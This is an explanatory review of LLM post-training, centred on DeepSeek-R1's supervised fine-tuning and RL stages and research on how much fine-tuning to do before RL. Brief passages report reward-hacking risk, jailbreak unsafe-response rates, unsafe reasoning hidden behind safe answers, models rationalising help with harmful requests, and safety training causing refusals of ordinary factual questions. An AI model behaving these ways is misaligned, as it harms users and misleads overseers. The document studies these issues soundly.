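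Guo and colleagues tested the language-consistency reward on a 7B Qwen model fine-tuned on the same cold-start data. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more over about 5,000 RL steps. With it, language consistency stayed stable, maths performance was about the same and programming performance fell slightly. The reward therefore did little harm to performance, at least for a model of this size. The experiment also shows that clean SFT examples aren't enough to prevent language mixing during a long RL run.

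Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, give a theoretical explanation. They measure language drift as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between human language and the model's output:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

This is zero when the model $\pi$ writes exactly as people would after the prompt $x$, and grows as the model gives less probability to what people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that SFT on a fixed set of examples keeps the drift below a finite limit, because the loss ties the model to those examples. RL that rewards only the final answer has no such limit, since every chain of thought that leads to the right answer gets the same reward. Their RL result holds for every starting model, including one that has had a cold start.

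The theorem describes what can happen under RL, and drift in a real training run may be modest. Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best achievable reward. This is less serious than it sounds, because their measure counts a model as drifting even if it only becomes more certain of the right answer than human writers would be.

Measurements of R1's readability differ. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose graded the reasoning of 14 models. R1 and R1-Zero often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before returning to a coherent final answer, while Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, repeats the R1 test with the same code but a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5,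 whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original test. Some of the illegibility may have come from how the first host ran the model, so a developer should check readability on the system that will serve users.

### The second supervised stage

Once the first RL run had converged, DeepSeek used the resulting model to write new training examples, then fine-tuned the original DeepSeek-V3-Base on them. The released R1 therefore uses data from the cold start and the first RL stage, but not their weights. Its weights come from a conventional sequence of a large SFT stage followed by RL.

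Only DeepSeek-R1's first SFT set was small. The second has 804,745 examples, about 86% as many as Tülu 3's. Its examples average 5,355 tokens, so one pass covers about 4.3 billion tokens, and the two passes that the preprint reports cover about 8.6 billion.

About 600,000 of the examples are reasoning problems, which DeepSeek built by rejection sampling, in which the RL-trained model answered each prompt several times and the team kept only correct responses. When a rule could not check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with a reference answer. The team also removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and partly reuse DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought for some of these, but not for greetings such as "hello".

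Counting examples understates how much of this mixture is maths and code, which account for about 92% of the tokens. General tasks make up 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, because their responses are short.

The retrained model scored 78.1 on AIME, compared with 74.0 for the RL model that generated most of its training data. Its score on Aider-Polyglot was also higher, at 44.8 compared with 25.6, which DeepSeek attributes to the added software engineering data. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the base model on filtered output from an RL model can therefore reproduce the gains from RL.

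The final RL stage ran for 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept the automatic rewards for reasoning and, in the last 400 steps only, added general prompts, scored by two learned reward models. It limited this part to 400 steps because longer training on the preference reward risked reward hacking. To train the helpfulness model, the team had DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair of responses four times, in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The helpfulness model scores only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. This stage barely changed the maths scores but raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 62.1 to 87.6.

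### Where safety training goes

Tülu 3 included safety examples in its first SFT stage. R1's cold-start examples were mainly about reasoning, so safety training had to come later. DeepSeek trained the second reward model on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe. This reward model scores the chain of thought as well as the answer. The general examples in the second SFT stage may have included some refusals, but DeepSeek doesn't list safety as a separate category for that stage.

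On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 risky questions, Guo and colleagues judged 25.2% of R1's responses unsafe, compared with 17.6% of DeepSeek-V3's. When they added jailbreak instructions, the figures rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. DeepSeek's public service runs an external filter, in which V3 reviews suspicious conversations. With the filter, only 4.3% of R1's responses to jailbreaks were unsafe, mostly because the system refused 87.3% of the requests. Anyone who downloads R1 has to supply their own filter.

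R1's reasoning can also contain unsafe content that its final answer leaves out. On HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, R1's safety score was 58.0 when graders saw only the answer and 35.0 when they also saw the chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes much of R1's weakness on this test to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. These scores don't prove that late safety training causes the problem, because R1 and DeepSeek-V3 also differ in how they reason. According to the preprint, safety training also taught R1 to refuse some questions on a Chinese factual test, where it scored 63.7 but would have scored above 70 without that training.

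The Korean company Upstage gave its model safety training before RL, and again after reasoning RL had changed the model. Its *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes SFT examples for 38 categories of risk, including harmless questions that look dangerous, and further safety training in the final preference-tuning phase. A developer who uses a small, reasoning-only cold start can still add safety training at the end, but earlier checkpoints may not be safe to release.

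### When a stronger teacher is available

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train smaller models from other companies. It then compared distillation with RL on the same base model, Qwen 2.5 32B, by training one copy with more than 10,000 steps of RL and no SFT, and another with SFT on R1's data and no RL.

| Qwen 2.5 32B base | RL only | SFT on R1's data only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
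| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Weaker base models may benefit even more. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.4 on AIME after SFT on R1's data, but only 0.2 after Zeng and colleagues trained the same base model with RL. Their run used only about 8,000 mostly easier problems, so the gap exaggerates the difference between the methods.

A developer with access to a stronger reasoning model should therefore usually start with SFT on that model's responses. The comparison leaves out the cost of training the teacher, but someone else has often paid it. RL is still useful after SFT. DeepSeek says in the preprint that RL brought significant further gains to the distilled models, though it gives no figures. The student also remained below R1's score of 79.8 on AIME. A developer whose model is already the strongest available has no teacher to copy and has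 to use RL to find better reasoning.

The experiment doesn't show how many supervised examples would be enough before RL, because neither copy had both supervised fine-tuning and RL. The survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that open distillation projects have used from about 10,000 to more than a million examples.

The highest-scoring teacher model may not write the most useful examples. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which weaker models were given partial reasoning from 12 stronger models and had to finish the tasks. Reasoning from the best-performing models helped the least. Because the weaker models only read the reasoning and did not train on it, the result doesn't justify ruling out the strongest teacher, but it is a reason to compare several teachers in a small SFT run first.

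### What other developers did

Alibaba's Qwen3 comes closest to R1's design. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL post-training, lists Qwen3's stages as a cold start on long chains of thought, RL on checkable tasks, a stage that combines different abilities, and general RL. Other developers have recently done much more SFT before their first RL run.

| Model | SFT before the first RL run | What followed |
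|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Thousands of examples, mostly rewritten R1-Zero output | RL, large SFT, RL |
| Solar Open | Curated and largely synthetic; two tool-use sets alone have 338,983 examples | Reasoning RL, then preference tuning |
| ZAYA1-8B | 660 billion tokens of chat, maths, code, reasoning and tool use | Four RL stages |
| Rufus-Air | 9.01 million examples, 27 billion trained tokens | Reasoning, coding and instruction RL, tool-use training, then RL from human feedback |

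Upstage generated Solar Open's tool-use examples by simulating tasks and users. Those two sets contain about 4.3 billion tokens, as many as R1's entire second SFT set. Upstage also added successful responses from preliminary RL runs to its SFT data, much as DeepSeek did. Its main reasoning RL then used about 200,000 prompts.

The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes by far the largest SFT stage, with about 77 times as many tokens as R1's second SFT used over two passes. At that scale, the distinction between SFT and continued pretraining means little. The stage taught the model the chat format and instruction following, and continued reasoning training that had begun earlier.

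*Rufus-Air* (2026) rejects using only a small supervised set, stating that "SFT is not merely a warm-up." Its 9 million examples include maths solutions and long records of a model working on code, which together make up 19% of the examples but 49% of the trained tokens.

These four models are not a representative sample, but they show that R1's small first stage did not become a general rule. One likely reason is that examples of long reasoning became easier to get. In 2024 DeepSeek had few sources to imitate and had to produce its own examples with R1-Zero. Later developers could collect them from R1 and other open models, which made a large SFT stage much easier to build. Their choices reflect the available data as much as what RL requires. Measuring what RL requires takes experiments that vary the SFT stage while keeping the RL run the same.

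## Testing how much supervised fine-tuning to do before reinforcement learning

The best-known experiment on this question is in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which appeared in the same month as R1. Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained a model under one set of rules and tested it under another. This is an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, meaning that the training data did not contain the variant of the task used in the test. The experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title, which became a slogan. Later work has qualified that claim further.

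### Changing the rules after training

The model was Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images. In the first task, a card game, it had to combine the values of four cards, using each exactly once, to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the OOD test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included this rule. For example, with an ace, a 3, a king and a 6, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 makes 24 under the training rule. Under the new rule the same formula gives 33, and a correct answer is (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

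The second task was to follow written directions through city streets. The model learned to answer with compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use relative ones such as "slightly right". Chu and colleagues also changed what the model saw by switching from black to red cards and from New York to other cities.

They first gave the model some SFT. From that checkpoint they continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal compute for the two.

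| What changed in the test | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values (images) | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Direction words (images) | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour (images) | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City (images) | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The harm from extra SFT is clearer than the benefit from RL. After RL, the model still failed 85% of the card games with new values. The scores for direction words count single steps, but a route succeeds only if every step is right. With images and new direction words, the model completed no more than 1% of whole routes after either method. The large gain in new cities was measured on only 18 routes.

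The RL runs also relied on a checking program that flagged wrong answers and let the model try again, up to five times per card game. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, RL improved the OOD card score by 0.5 points. With ten attempts and the same compute, RL improved it by 6.0 points.

### Too little and too much SFT

The RL models in "SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes" had all had SFT first, which the title doesn't mention. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model in the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses, and the checker couldn't extract an answer to reward. They say this does not contradict the R1-Zero result because the two experiments used different base models.

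The strict answer format may have contributed, since the model had to return a structured record of the cards, their values and the formula. Zeng and colleagues successfully trained Llama 3.1 8B without SFT, using a simpler prompt and no format requirement.

RL also failed after too much SFT. The team started RL from a navigation checkpoint that had received so much SFT that its accuracy with the new direction words was below 1%. RL did not restore that accuracy, and the model kept following the training rule. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys other studies with the same pattern, in which RL recovers some of the out-of-distribution performance lost during SFT but cannot fully recover it once the model has overfitted.

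### Varied prompts and reasoning traces

Chu and colleagues attributed the memorization to SFT itself. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the training prompts instead. Every prompt stated the same card values, so the model could ignore the sentence stating them without doing worse in training.

To test this, they stated a new rule in the prompt but graded the answers by the old one. Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on answers alone, succeeded in 68% of these games, close to its 71% under the normal training rule. The model could still play the game but had stopped using the rule stated in the prompt.

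They then tried two remedies: varying the card values stated in the training prompts and adding written reasoning to the examples. The table shows the percentage of games that Llama solved.

| Training | Training rule | Face cards all 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
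| SFT on reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 18 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 23 |
| RL after brief SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 37 |

Varied prompts taught the model to use the stated rule, but it still failed with numbers above 10, which it had not seen in training. Reasoning examples largely solved both problems. On Chu and colleagues' own rule change, SFT with varied prompts and reasoning examples beat RL by 89 to 76, although RL remained better with five cards.

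This shows that the slogan doesn't always hold, but not that RL is unnecessary. The reasoning used for SFT came from a Qwen3 8B model that Lin and colleagues had already trained on the game with RL, so the SFT results depended on RL. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which a developer can't do without knowing what changes the model will face.

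### Longer training

Ending SFT too soon may also make a model look as if it generalizes badly. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned the Qwen3 14B base model on 20,480 maths problems with long, checked reasoning. Their OOD tests covered other subjects and skills. After one pass through the data, maths scores had risen greatly, but some OOD scores had barely risen and others had fallen.

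After eight passes, most of those scores had recovered to above the base model's. LiveCodeBench rose from 37.5 to 55.1, GPQA Diamond from 44.1 to 63.3 and IFEval from 64.2 to 68.9. Responses became much longer early in training, when performance was weakest, and then shortened as performance recovered. Very long, unproductive responses may therefore be a sign that SFT needs to continue.

The recovery depended on the model and the data. A 1.7B model gained little or got worse. The 14B model's LiveCodeBench score fell to 20.4 when the team replaced the long reasoning with short human-written solutions of mixed quality. Safety got worse even when reasoning improved. In 67.3% of responses to harmful requests, the model's reasoning justified helping, for example "for educational purposes", and the model then helped. The rate was 6.3% for the base model and 31.0% after SFT on the same solutions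 without the long reasoning.

Ren and colleagues also compared eight passes over about 2,500 examples with one pass over about 20,000, using the same number of training steps and the same batch size. The model trained on the smaller set scored 61.7 on AIME 2024, and the one trained on the larger set scored 48.0. A model trained with eight passes over the full set, in larger batches, scored 66.0. The number of examples is therefore a poor measure of how much SFT a model has had without the number of passes.

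### Hard examples as an explanation

In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) suggest that the difference in generalization comes largely from which examples each method learns from. GRPO learns nothing from questions that the model always or never solves, so it effectively trains on questions of medium difficulty. SFT trains on every example, and the team found that the hardest ones produced the largest updates.

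They had vision-language models attempt each training question eight times, and sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard. They then ran SFT on equal-sized sets of each. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training on hard examples raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 7.1 points but lowered it on artistic pictures of objects by 14.1 points. Training on medium examples raised accuracy by 7.3 points on the photographs and 1.4 points on the artistic pictures.

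Removing only the hard examples from the full training set gave an average OOD score of 62.1, compared with 59.5 for RL and 57.6 for ordinary SFT. This is good evidence for the explanation in image recognition, where most of the tests were, but the explanation is less complete for RL in general. When Lu and colleagues updated all the parameters of a 3B model instead of a small added set, RL beat SFT on medium examples by 50.6 to 45.0 on the artistic pictures.

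Filtering also has a drawback if the developer plans to run RL afterwards, because it removes the problems that RL can't learn from without SFT.

### Bugs in the SFT baselines

In 2025, several groups proposed combining imitation and RL in a single stage and reported better results than SFT followed by RL. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) traced much of this advantage to two software bugs that had weakened the SFT models used for comparison.

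The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch is too large for a GPU's memory, the software processes the batch in small pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. With one memory-saving option switched on, DeepSpeed used only the gradients from the first piece. If a batch had eight equal pieces, seven-eighths of its examples had no effect. The other bug was the loss-averaging mistake that the Tülu 3 team had avoided.

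Fixing both bugs raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average SFT score across six tests from 48.3 to 54.0, and fixing the DeepSpeed bug alone raised it to 53.4. The combined methods ran on different software, so the DeepSpeed bug had lowered scores only for the approach they were compared with.

The team then repeated the comparison, fine-tuning each model on about 46,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, with three passes over the data, then training it with 500 steps of GRPO. The table shows average maths scores over six tests for Qwen and five for Llama.

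| | SFT only | SFT, then RL | Best combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.2 | 57.0 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 |

On Llama, RL after SFT began with about 60% of the possible reward, while the combined methods that the team re-ran began near zero. The exact size of the Llama gap is uncertain because the 21.5 comes from an earlier paper that used a different prompt. With Qwen, a combined method also remained ahead on out-of-distribution tests of science and general knowledge, by 62.5 to 59.9.

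Limozin and colleagues did not test RL alone. Their results favour separate stages over combined ones, but they say nothing direct about skipping SFT.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested RL alone on Qwen 2.5 7B in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*. The model's score quickly rose to about 71.5 points and then levelled off, with an estimated ceiling of 74.3. SFT on up to 889,000 solutions by R1 improved the score more slowly but reached 76.9, and RL after SFT raised it further. The team also found that larger SFT datasets raised the ceiling after RL, and that harder examples raised it further.

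This result is direct evidence against using a very small SFT stage for a model of this size with a much stronger teacher. The comparison is not entirely even, since the RL-only runs used about 37,000 problems and the ceiling is projected from a fitted curve. The result also doesn't apply to a developer in DeepSeek's position, with a far larger base model and no such teacher.

### Choosing when to stop

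Ding and colleagues split the final ceiling into two parts:

$$A_{\text{post}} = P_{\text{sft}} + PL_{\text{rl}}$$

$P_{\text{sft}}$ is the score after SFT, and $PL_{\text{rl}}$ is the most that RL can add to it. More SFT can raise $P_{\text{sft}}$ but lower $PL_{\text{rl}}$, so the checkpoint with the best SFT score may not give the best final model.

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models and found many cases where a higher score after SFT did not lead to a higher score after RL. In a set of Llama 3 8B models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL. Eight passes over the same data gave a better score after SFT than two passes did, but a worse score after RL. Training on the shortest examples also raised SFT scores quickly but led to weaker results after RL. For Qwen3 models, repeated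 passes of SFT raised the score before RL but lowered the score after it. In some cases, models trained with SFT and then RL did substantially worse than base models trained with RL alone.

For example, suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the others, while model B solves every problem 40% of the time. A has the higher accuracy, 50% to 40%. But if each model writes 16 responses per problem, A's responses to any given problem are all correct or all wrong, so GRPO can't improve A. Nearly every group of responses from B contains both correct and wrong ones, which GRPO can use to improve B.

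Pass@k distinguishes A from B, because at k = 16 A still scores 50% while B scores almost 100%. Kang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring pass@k at a large k before RL. Their other guide is validation loss, the SFT loss on examples kept out of training. With repeated passes over the training data, this loss eventually rose sharply even while accuracy kept improving, and those models gained less from RL. Compared with the SFT score alone, the two measures explained more of the variation in results after RL, raising the share explained by up to 0.5.

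These results favor starting RL from a checkpoint saved before heavy overfitting, but they don't show that even earlier checkpoints are better. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites Ding and colleagues for the finding that early SFT checkpoints are better for RL. Ding and colleagues' paper itself recommends waiting until validation loss has stopped falling or has begun to rise slightly. This is compatible with Kang and colleagues' warning about a sharp rise. It also avoids stopping during the early dip that Ren and colleagues observed, although they did not run RL from those checkpoints.

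Loss is less reliable for choosing which examples to use. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on reasoning from a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave a much lower training loss than fine-tuning on reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but worse results on reasoning tests. A developer comparing datasets should at least measure loss on the same validation set.

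Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest at the start of RL may not finish highest. A trial of RL from each checkpoint is therefore an alternative, but it can mislead unless it is long.

### Weak and strong base models

Research on vision-language models suggests that the right amount of SFT also depends on how capable the base model is. Yu and colleagues report one study in which SFT before RL helped mainly when the base model was weak and could do harm when it was strong. They cite another in which SFT impaired the RL that followed, and a third in which RL alone could beat several ways of combining the two, including SFT followed by RL.

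Chu and colleagues' failed runs fit this pattern, since their base model could not produce answers that the checker could read. Kang and colleagues found similar harm in text-only Qwen3 models. A developer with a strong base model should therefore include RL without SFT in the comparison and run it for as long as the other candidates.
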